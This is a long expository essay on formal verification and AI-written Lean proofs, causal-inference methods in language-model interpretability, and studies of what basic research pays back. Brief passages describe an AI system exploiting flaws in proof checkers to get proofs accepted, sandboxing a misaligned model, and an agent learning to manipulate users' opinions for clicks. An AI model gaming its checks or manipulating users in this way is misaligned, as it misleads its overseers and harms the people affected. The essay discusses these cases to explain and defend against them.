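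This reply is convincing for pumps, power grids and other systems with measurable limits, but much weaker for a general assistant, because ruling out a catastrophe still requires a model of how text on a screen could lead to one. Some supporters have also become more modest. The newsletter dropped its old name, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, in late 2025 because the idea seemed "very scifi" and the word "guarantee" suited a single perfect defence better than several imperfect ones. The UK government has funded the more ambitious version through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up.

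### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, verification depended mostly on the time of people with rare skills. By 2026, AI systems could do much of this work. Many of their proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 and that has a small trusted kernel like LCF's. *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, states that Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University were developing it. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that now maintains Lean, lists private donors and foundations as its main supporters, and in July 2026 it received its largest donation yet from Amazon's automated reasoning group. It is unconfirmed whether public grants helped pay for Lean's early development.

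On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs came with Lean versions. A mathematician can verify such a result by checking that the Lean statement matches the problem and letting Lean's kernel check the proof. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had begun their own project to formalise that theorem in December 2023.

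Software verification also requires less labour than it used to. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, described in the newsletter, language models had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 27% in Lean. On a related Dafny test, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures predate the models that proved VP ≠ VNP. In July 2026 Microsoft Research reported using Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library that Microsoft products rely on, but how much of that proof AI wrote is unconfirmed.

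The total saving is hard to estimate in money because the computing cost of the largest AI proofs is unconfirmed. The effect on which proofs people attempt is clearer. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay for philanthropists, argues that researchers designed today's tools for a world in which a proof could take a doctoral student a year. They therefore chose problems that a solver could finish alone or one student could manage. If proofs took little time and money, it would be reasonable to try to prove that a program as large as Microsoft Word is immune to a whole class of attack.

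Mathematics is easier to specify than software, however. The statement of VP ≠ VNP is short, and experts agreed on it decades ago, whereas the purpose of an old program may be scattered across emails and bug reports or known only to people who have retired. According to the essay, an AI system rewriting such a program would not know everything the program was meant to do. In a reply to the essay, one researcher expects this to matter less over time, because AI could redesign a whole power plant around the simple aim of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements of one old component. Someone would still have to define "safely" for the new design.

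As proofs become easier to produce, the reliability of the tools that check them matters more. The essay's author used an AI model to search five verification tools for flaws that would let them accept a false proof, and found confirmed flaws in four. A system trained to get proofs accepted would be rewarded for exploiting such a flaw, just as a policy is rewarded for exploiting errors in its reward model. In June 2026, Lean's developers and users gained Comparator, a tool that independently rechecks submitted proofs.

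### A wrong specification in verified code

A dispute in February 2026 showed how a specification can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. CE Labs, which publishes libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts, had stated that the verified code had no known bugs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, by the rival firm Symbolic Software, reported one false statement in a proof and two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

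The simplest error was in a rounding rule. To divide and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor, divide, and drop the fraction. The specification added 1,664, which was right for the preceding function but not for this one, so in one setting an input of 0 gave 832 instead of 0. The mistake had been there since August 2024.

The working code was correct but did not match its specification, which had the wrong formula. Trying to complete the proof would have exposed the error, but the project's settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it. The documentation still listed that part as verified. CE Labs' answer to these three findings is unconfirmed.

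This was a failure to run the proof, and more computing time could have prevented it. It would be worse if the code and the specification contained the same mistake, perhaps because one person misread the standard and wrote both. The proof would then succeed, as it would for the division program that never divides. AI systems that write the specification, the code and the proof together could easily produce such errors, and even a perfect checker would not catch them, so somebody has to compare the specification with what people want.

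### How much alignment research uses proof

As of 2026, none of the main methods for aligning language models depends on formal verification. RLHF and adversarial training rely on examples, scores and tests. Nobody has a confirmed proof that a leading language model is honest or will follow its developers' intentions, or a specification from which to start one.

Proof checkers can still be useful in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. The reward is hard to game, but training on it makes a system better at proving theorems without making it better aligned.

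Formal proof is most practical for safety when applied to the ordinary software around a model. It is hard to specify a good answer, but another reply to the essay points out that it is easy to specify a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The specification can say that no program inside may write to any file outside. seL4 and Amazon's access system suggest that engineers can prove such properties for software in heavy use. The US military is also trying to spread these methods. In *Provable Security*, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to defence acquisition programmes, and quotes a Senate committee's request for a strategy to bring the agency's formal methods into production across the defence department. He lists a shortage of experts among the remaining obstacles, and AI-written proofs may ease that shortage.

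A verified sandbox would limit what a misaligned model could do to other computers, whatever the model's goals. It would not stop the model from giving a person harmful advice, because the sandbox has to let the model's answers reach people.

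## 1921 to 2026: Causal inference, from animal breeding to the insides of language models

Interpretability researchers draw on causal inference to find out how a model reaches its answers, which a proof about the model's sandbox does not explain. Part of causal inference began with research on guinea pigs.

### Wright's path coefficients

The geneticist Sewall Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contribute to the patterns on guinea pigs' coats. Littermates tend to look alike, but they share both parents and surroundings, so the correlation between them cannot separate the two causes. Wright separated them by combining correlations with what he already knew about inheritance, a method he introduced in 1918 and set out more fully in 1921.

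Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, reconstructs the calculation. Wright drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave the arrow a path coefficient, whose square is the share of the effect's variation that the cause accounts for. Let *h*, *e* and *d* be the coefficients for heredity, the surroundings that littermates share, and irregularities in development. If these causes are independent and there are no others,

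h² + e² + d² = 1

To predict the correlation *r* between two littermates, Wright multiplied the coefficients along each path that connects them, then added the results:

r = 2h²a²b² + e²

The first term covers two paths, one through each parent. The coefficient *b* is for the step from a parent to its egg or sperm cell, and *a* is for the step from that cell to the offspring. When mating is random, a² and b² each equal one half under Mendel's laws, so r = h²/2 + e². With further equations of this kind, Wright could solve for the unknown coefficients. He attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities in development, which left almost nothing for shared surroundings.

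Wright worked for the US Department of Agriculture, which also sponsored Bradley's taste tests. A blog post, *Method of path coefficients, 1921* (2014), gives his title as Senior Animal Husbandman in the department's Bureau of Animal Industry. He had invented the method as a graduate student, so the department probably paid for its development but not the original idea.

Few statisticians responded. Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, held that causation was only a limiting case of correlation and that science should replace the idea of causation with that of correlation. His follower Henry Niles attacked Wright's method in 1922 and 1923. Niles gave examples in which it seemed to produce impossible coefficients, but he had left the arrowheads off his diagrams. His better objection was that every cause has earlier causes, so a true diagram would have to cover the whole universe. Wright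 answered only that isolating a small part worked in practice. The modern answer is that a diagram can omit earlier causes if the outside influences on its different variables are independent.

Dong argues that Pearson's hostility was only one reason for the neglect. Statisticians were not yet used to assuming a process behind their data, and Wright could not give his diagrams a rigorous foundation. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan revived the method in 1966.

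### Potential outcomes and the do-operator

In 1974 Donald Rubin developed another approach, which Jerzy Neyman had anticipated in 1923. It defines an effect by comparing two potential outcomes for the same person, such as a patient's health with a drug and without it. A doctor can observe only one. Randomised trials get around this by assigning the drug at random, so the two groups are alike on average. Without a trial, researchers must assume they have accounted for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

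Suppose doctors treat 200 patients and give a drug mainly to those who are severely ill:

| | Mild cases that recovered | Severe cases that recovered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |
| Without the drug | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often overall than those who didn't, even though the drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both mild and severe cases. The overall comparison is misleading because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

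Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced a notation for this difference. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who happened to take the drug, which is 58%. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the rate if somebody gave it to everyone. In a diagram, "do" deletes every arrow that leads into the drug, because the patient's condition no longer decides who takes it. If severity is the only common cause, then

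P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) P(severity)

where the sum runs over mild and severe cases. Half the patients are mild cases, so the result is (90% + 50%)/2, or 70%. The same calculation without the drug gives 60%. The answer depends on the diagram, and the table alone cannot show that the diagram is complete.

### Direct and indirect effects

A cause can also work through something in between, called a mediator. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl later renamed them "natural" effects, according to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015). In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl connected these ideas to path analysis and extended them to causes whose effects do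 not simply add up.

Let Y(x, z) be the outcome when the cause is *x* and the mediator is *z*, and let Z(x) be the value the mediator takes when the cause is *x*. If the cause changes from 0 to 1,

total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

Researchers find the direct effect by changing the cause while keeping the mediator at its old value. They find the indirect effect by leaving the cause alone and giving the mediator the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

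Suppose Z = 0.8X and Y = 0.2X + 0.5Z. Raising X from 0 to 1 raises Z from 0 to 0.8. The direct effect of X on Y is 0.2, the indirect effect through Z is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.6. This calculation follows Wright's rule of multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products.

The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect when the causes interact. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, although the total effect is a recovery. A neural network can contain many such interactions, so an experiment that changes one part at a time can miss parts that matter only together.

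Y(0, Z(1)) is the outcome for an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as treatment would have led them to take. Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring such an outcome would require testing the same people both with and without treatment. Medical researchers therefore rely on assumptions that remain controversial.

Pearl's 2001 paper had support from NSF, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which had also paid for the project on Klopf's theory. The funding for the work of Neyman, Rubin, and Robins and Greenland is unconfirmed.

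### A network's units as mediators

This obstacle doesn't exist inside a neural network, because a researcher can run the same sentence repeatedly and change one internal value each time. The network's wiring is also a complete causal diagram from input to output, so Niles's objection doesn't apply. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used these interventions to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

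Given "The nurse said that", one version of GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect of changing the word. To find how much of that effect passes through a particular unit, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave the unit the value it had taken for "man". The result is Y(0, Z(1)), the combination that a clinical trial cannot observe.

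They also tested attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. On sentences where the reader has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Most of the influential heads were in the middle layers, and a network with random weights showed no such pattern. Many of the other heads had the opposite effect, which is one reason why so few heads could match the whole set.

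Vig and colleagues took their definitions from Pearl and expressed the effects as proportions, an option his paper had mentioned. They reused the same formula 19 years after Pearl's paper and 99 years after Wright's 1921 account of path coefficients. A Siebel Fellowship and a Harvard research initiative supported two of the researchers, and another worked at the Palo Alto Research Center, a company laboratory.

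### Copying a state from one run to another

Researchers now call the general technique activation patching. To find where a model represents the difference between "nurse" and "man", a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the sentence with "man" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the sentence with "nurse" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".
3. Run the "nurse" sentence again, but at one chosen layer and word, replace the model's value with the saved one.
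4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.

If "he" becomes much more likely, the copied value carries information that the rest of the model can use to predict the pronoun. Repeating steps 3 and 4 at other places maps where that information is. The weights never change, so the next ordinary run is unaffected.

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching to identify a circuit, a group of components that work together, in GPT-2. The circuit helps the model name the recipient of something, for example by completing "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Patching also works on larger models, but it can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The copied value may then activate a route that the model does not usually use. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a related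 illusion, in which patching a direction produced the expected change in the model's behaviour even though that behaviour did not normally depend on the direction.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability researchers rarely state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Two people who coded a further 30 papers found no such section either, but they worked only from abstracts and publication details. The first ten papers include prominent work, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so their count does not show how common the omission is.

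One of the ten was Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal states into many separate features. Researchers can raise or lower a feature and watch the output to test whether the feature has an effect, but this does not test whether the model itself divides information that way. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features from a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, so a list of features depends partly on the autoencoder that produced it.

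### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of patching called causal tracing to find where language models store facts. They added noise to the name of a subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. The results pointed to middle layers, and the researchers edited the weights there to replace one fact with another.

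In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes that causal tracing builds on the same logic of intervention as the work of Vig and colleagues. Whether Meng's group took the method from them is unconfirmed, and so is the source of the group's funding.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing weights somewhere other than where tracing had located it. The tracing results did not help in choosing the best layer for replacing one fact with another. The results helped somewhat to predict the success of one other kind of edit, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

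The tracing experiments may still be right. Restoring a value tests whether information at that point can bring back an answer during one run, while an edit permanently changes how the model computes. A later layer can override what an earlier one supplied, so an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the information first appears. Anyone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour therefore has to test whether the edit removes it.

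### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with an algorithm simple enough for people to understand. Theorists including Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern had worked out what it means for one causal model to be a simplified version of another, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2021.

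Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate causal abstraction with a puzzle in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The puzzle presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An algorithm could solve it by checking each pair and comparing the results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher picks a part of the network that might hold the result for the first pair. Suppose both pairs match in one run, so the answer is "yes", but the first pair does not match in a second run. If the algorithm repeats the first run using the second run's result for the first pair, its answer changes to "no". The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying that part's values from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "no". Interchange intervention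 accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

In a network built by hand, two units can hold the first result by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both zero only when the inputs match. Training usually spreads information over many units, so Geiger and colleagues use distributed alignment search, which learns how to rotate the network's internal values so that one coordinate corresponds to the variable.

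Suppose the network stores the variable in the sum of two units, whose values are 3 and 1 in one run and 1 and 5 in another. The researcher copies the second run's sum, 6, into the first run but keeps the first run's difference, 2. The units then become 4 and 2. Neither unit had its new value in either run, but the first run now has the second run's value of the stored variable.

This worked for the network trained on the puzzle, where looking for separate groups of units had failed. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. When Alpaca judged whether a price lay between two numbers, its behaviour under intervention matched that of an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables.

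### Whether any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a simple map from the network's values to the algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that each input produces a distinct internal state. A complicated enough map can then assign each state the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the map can select a state that leads to the same answer as the algorithm. The match is then little evidence of how the network works, because the map is carrying out the algorithm's computation.

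They also ran experiments on Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to test an algorithm for the task with Juana and Kristi. With a complicated map, agreement reached 100% even in models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a linear map, agreement rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training.

This is a strong objection to relying on agreement alone, but the same experiments suggest a remedy, which is to test the map on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on names that were not in its training data, agreement was low, because the map had been fitted to the training examples without capturing a general procedure. ETH Zurich, a public university, provided the computers for this work, and the first author thanks his parents for financial support.

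Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They reply that a perfect match under interventions is a reasonable minimum for saying that a system implements an algorithm, but that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the same procedure should work for arrows pointing up or down. They cite evidence from 2025 that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. Predicting behavior on altered tasks is a much better test of an explanation than another high score on familiar examples.

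Restricting researchers to simple maps does not remove the problem, though. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a model. Suppose one unit records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything, and another makes the next verb plural when it is positive and singular when it is negative. The two units are −3 and −1 for "the man next to the counter", and 3 and −1 for "the woman next to the counter". If a researcher copies the sum of the two units from the second sentence into the first and keeps the first's difference, the units become 0 and 2. The model then writes "are" instead of "is", as if it chose verbs by gender.

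The mistake is visible in this example because the unaltered model writes "is" after both sentences. It would be harder to notice if the proposed algorithm and the model normally gave the same answers. The researchers found such false features in trained models when they tested grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Other work has tried to make the method more informative. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes knowing that an algorithm and a network agree under intervention from knowing which part of the network represents each variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces a single average score, such as 80% accuracy, with a search for the inputs on which an explanation works, so that researchers can revise the algorithm for the remaining cases.

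### Which uses need the formal theory

Activation patching needs little more than the older idea of a controlled experiment, which is to change one thing, keep everything else the same and compare the results. A computer can do this almost perfectly. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues altered a language model's internal states and measured the effect on verb agreement without using mediation analysis. Patching would therefore probably have appeared even if Pearl had never defined natural effects. His definitions clarified what the experiments measure, but the hardest part of his theory, estimating effects when experiments are impossible, has little use inside a network that researchers can alter at will.

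Causal abstraction depends much more on formal theory. Without a definition of which maps between a network and an algorithm are allowed, researchers could not say precisely what it means for the network to implement the algorithm. They also could not have proved that the claim is uninformative when every map is allowed.

Alignment researchers also use causal diagrams to study systems that may not exist yet. Tom Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of an agent's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the agent's reward. If arrows lead from a decision through some variable to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. For example, a program rewarded for clicks could learn to change its users' opinions, because people with different opinions click on different posts. A designer could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the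 users' original opinions, which removes the path through changed opinions. The funding for this work is unconfirmed.

The diagram lets a designer look for such incentives before there is a program to experiment on. Its conclusions hold only if it includes every route from the posts to the reward. Niles's objection therefore applies here too, and the designer cannot answer it by examining the wiring of a finished network.

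## 1966 to 2026: Attempts to measure what basic research pays back

The US Department of Agriculture funded Wright's path coefficients along with many other projects, most of which left no trace in AI. Tracing a successful idea back to its grant cannot show how often such grants succeed. Since the 1960s, evaluators have tried to answer that question for weapons, medicines and computers.

### Project Hindsight

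In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research money had improved its weapons. It studied 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969) describes how a team compared each system with the one it replaced, listed the new technology and traced it back to "events". An event was the appearance of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams found 710 events. They had about three months for each system and traced its technology back only to the end of the Second World War, roughly 20 years.

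The department released a preview in 1966, which immediately caused controversy. Sherwin, who had overseen the project, and its director, Raymond Isenson, published a summary the next year. Nearly 95% of the events had been motivated by a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

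The lag between research and use may explain why there were so few. By the project's own figures, basic research on an assigned problem typically reached a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, about as long as the whole period the teams examined. Sherwin and Isenson accepted this, and wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

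Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also left out everything the two had in common. Newton's laws, for example, were not credited because both missiles in a pair depended on them. The evaluators thought that old science reached weapons mainly through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, which their method could not count. They doubted that anyone who did not know wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

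One of their findings supports a different argument for public funding. In a sample of important scientific events that they studied closely, the successful scientist had often disagreed with colleagues about which approach to take, moved elsewhere and found new funding. They concluded that every field needs more than one funder. Barto's experience fits this conclusion, since the Air Force funded his work on reinforcement learning years before NSF did.

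The evaluators had also hoped to calculate a return on research spending, but they failed. More than 80% of the events had been useful in more than one weapon, so they would have had to divide the cost of each event among several weapons. A single weapon might also combine a hundred or more advances, none of which improved it much alone.

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique that uses frozen gases. The researchers traced each innovation's history, going back as far as the 1850s and stopping when the innovation appeared.

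Ferrites are magnetic materials that early computers used for memory. The researchers traced the work behind them from crystal chemistry in 1895 through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, in company and public laboratories around the world. Activity peaked in the 1930s, and the first commercial use came in the early 1950s.

Across all five innovations, about 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge. Most of it was old by the time the innovation appeared:

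| Years before the innovation | Nonmission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

These figures make it possible to estimate what TRACES would have found with Hindsight's 20-year limit. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission research, and 30% of those, or 21, fell within the last 20 years. If the other 30 events followed the mission-oriented pattern, 62% of them, or about 19, also fell within that period. Nonmission research would then make up 21 of 40 events, or just over half instead of 70%.

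The limit accounts for part of the disagreement, but a drop to just over half is still far from 0.3%. The choice of technologies probably explains much of the rest, since Hindsight studied improvements to established kinds of weapon, while TRACES studied new products. The number of Hindsight events also fell steadily as the teams looked further back than about five years before a system's development. If a lot of older science lay just outside the window, one might expect the number to rise near the edge. Engineers improving a mature technology may in fact draw little on recent undirected science.

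The results also depend on how events were classified. The TRACES teams each sorted their own events, and people can easily disagree about whether a scientist in the 1930s had an application in mind. Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department found that directed research worked best, while NSF found that every innovation it examined originated in undirected research.

### Comroe and Dripps on medicine

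In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the tracing method to ten advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery. With the help of many consultants, they picked 529 key papers and judged that 41% had no clinical aim when the work was done. Supporters of basic research cited this figure for decades.

The 41% figure depends on which papers count as key, and a different panel could have picked others. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues in Britain tried to repeat the study and concluded that its method was neither repeatable nor reliable enough to guide policy. The study also didn't compare the key papers with research that led to no advances. If 41% of all medical papers had no clinical aim, then finding 41% among the key ones would give no reason to favour either kind of research.

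### From patents to papers to grants

Modern studies use citations instead of the panel. A patent has to list earlier work that bears on whether the invention is new, and this often includes scientific papers. Those papers acknowledge the grants that funded them, so a computer can trace patents to papers and then to grants, for hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) looked for patents that resulted from 365,380 grants made by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2007. Because the study started with the grants, it counted failures as well as successes. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one held by a university or hospital, and 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. Less than 1% led directly to a patent on an approved drug,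 and 5% produced research that such a patent cited.

They also compared basic and applied grants, using several definitions because scientists do not agree on one. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others. Grants not aimed at a disease seemed to take longer to contribute to a drug but to keep contributing for longer. These results are equally evidence against the views that basic research is useless and that it is far more productive than applied research.

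Patent citations can overstate the influence of research, because companies may cite a paper only to satisfy the patent office. Li and colleagues may also have understated that influence, because they could not count what scientists learned while training on a grant, or papers that influenced a patent only through another paper.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed longer chains of citations in 2017, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers from all fields. They found that 61% of patents led back to at least one paper, and that 80% of papers with any citations led forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. This shows that science and invention are closely connected, but a connection several steps long is weak evidence of any one paper's influence, because if every paper cites 30 others, three steps can reach 27,000 papers.

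### Accidents of funding

Linking patents to grants does not show that the grants caused the patents, because funders may favour work that would have succeeded anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in NIH's rules.

Reviewers score each application, and an NIH institute then funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. The last application funded is hardly better than the first one rejected. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and treated success among them as luck. If six of these applications come from one research area, chance should give it three grants. If it gets four, the extra grant is a windfall, worth about $1.6 million on average. Windfalls in one year did not predict windfalls in the next, which supports the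 assumption that they were luck. Comparing lucky and unlucky areas is therefore much like comparing the two groups in a drug trial.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area produced 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included patents on related subjects that did not cite NIH research, so the estimate accounts for companies that cut their own research when the government paid for similar work. Half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, so an evaluation limited to the intended disease would have missed them.

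The lags between funding and patents were long and varied. Fifteen years after funding, patents had cited research from more than 60% of grants for allergy and infectious diseases, but only 20% of those for mental health. Of grants made between 1980 and 1985, 20% had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, while grants from the early 1990s were on course to reach almost 40%. Science may have become quicker to apply, or companies may have started patenting discoveries earlier.

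The size of the effect also depends on how credit is shared, and the data cannot show which way of sharing it is right. If a patent draws on seven research areas, each might get a seventh of the credit, or full credit if the invention needed all seven. In a simpler analysis that did not use the windfalls, $10 million was associated with 2.5 patents under the first rule and 18.4 under the second.

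This is the strongest evidence so far that public research money causes private invention, but it comes from small funding increases in fields that were already well funded, with the average area receiving $41 million. It does not show the value of the first grant in a neglected field, such as the Air Force's support for Klopf's theory.

### Imagining a smaller NIH

In 2025 Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy asked which drugs rest on research that a smaller NIH would not have paid for. They took the grants made between 1980 and 2007 and used the reviewers' scores to find the bottom 40%, which they called "at risk". They then searched the patents on 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the results:

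| Test | Share of the drugs |
|---|---|
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded study | 59.4% |
| A patent cites at least one at-risk study | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of the patent's citations are to at-risk studies | 11.7% |
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 2.5% |

Clancy points out in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the method is easy for a non-specialist to follow. But the headline figure of more than 50% is easy to misread. A drug that cites several NIH studies is likely to cite at least one from the at-risk bottom 40% by chance. If it cites four, and each has a 40% chance of being at risk, the probability that at least one is at risk is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In the data, 59.4% of drugs were linked to NIH research and 51.4% cited an at-risk study, so the share of NIH-linked drugs that cited one was also 87%.

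The stricter tests are better evidence of dependence, though they may leave out important research that appeared only once in a long list. The researchers caution that a citation does not mean the drug could never have existed without the cited research. But a cut of that size would also have ended some scientists' careers, and patents do not record the work those people would have done afterward.

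The estimated public contribution is much larger when it includes basic research on the part of the body that a drug acts on. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved* (Ledley and Cleary, 2023) cites earlier research that connected more than $187 billion of NIH funding to 356 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, or about $525 million per drug. This figure measures government spending on related science, not what the spending achieved.

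### Computing

Such studies are harder to do outside medicine. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat says biomedical research may be the best field for them, because records link grants to papers and link patents to drugs, and because patents are probably a better sign of innovation in the life sciences than elsewhere. For computing, most of the evidence consists of histories.

The National Research Council estimates that the US government supplied about three-quarters of the money for the computer field before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35% in 1963. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI had private funding instead. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. But from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council, DARPA provided most of the country's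 support for AI, and for the first 10 to 15 years leading researchers felt almost no pressure to produce applications.

The Whirlwind computer shows how much an assessment can depend on its date. It began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator, and its leader, Jay Forrester, planned to spend two years and $875,000 on it. By 1947 he expected it to cost almost $3 million. In 1949 it took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics, and an evaluator that year would have seen an unfinished simulator at more than three times its original budget. The office later planned to cut the project's annual funding by more than three-quarters. Whirlwind became the first general-purpose digital computer to work in real time, and contributed to US air defences and to magnetic-core memory.

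A history written 50 years later has the opposite weakness. The council chose to review prominent programmes that had a profound influence, so its account cannot show how many expensive projects failed.

The same problem affects the most striking figure for computing. In the Communications of the ACM special issue, the computer scientist David Patterson looks back on five government-funded projects from his career at one university. He estimates that the resulting products generated sales of about 10,000 times the government's funding and taxes of more than 1,000 times that funding.

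Sales don't measure the return on research, because the price of a computer has to cover its parts, the factory, wages, and the company's own research. Suppose a $10 million project leads to products with sales of $100 billion, which cost $90 billion to develop, make and sell, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If companies would otherwise have sold a slightly worse design and made $9 billion, the project added $1 billion to their profits. That is 100 times what the project cost, while sales are 10,000 times what it cost. Neither sales nor profits measure what customers may have gained. Taxes are closer to what a government gets back, but people would also have paid tax on whatever they bought instead.

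Patterson's five projects were also unusually successful, and an average over many grants is much lower. In an earlier draft of their study of windfalls, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a dollar of NIH funding led to $2 in expected lifetime drug sales. The figure fell to 70 cents when they valued each drug at the median instead of the average, because a few very profitable drugs raise the average. Medicine and computing are different industries, but much of the gap between 2 and 10,000 comes from whether the calculation includes the grants that led to nothing.

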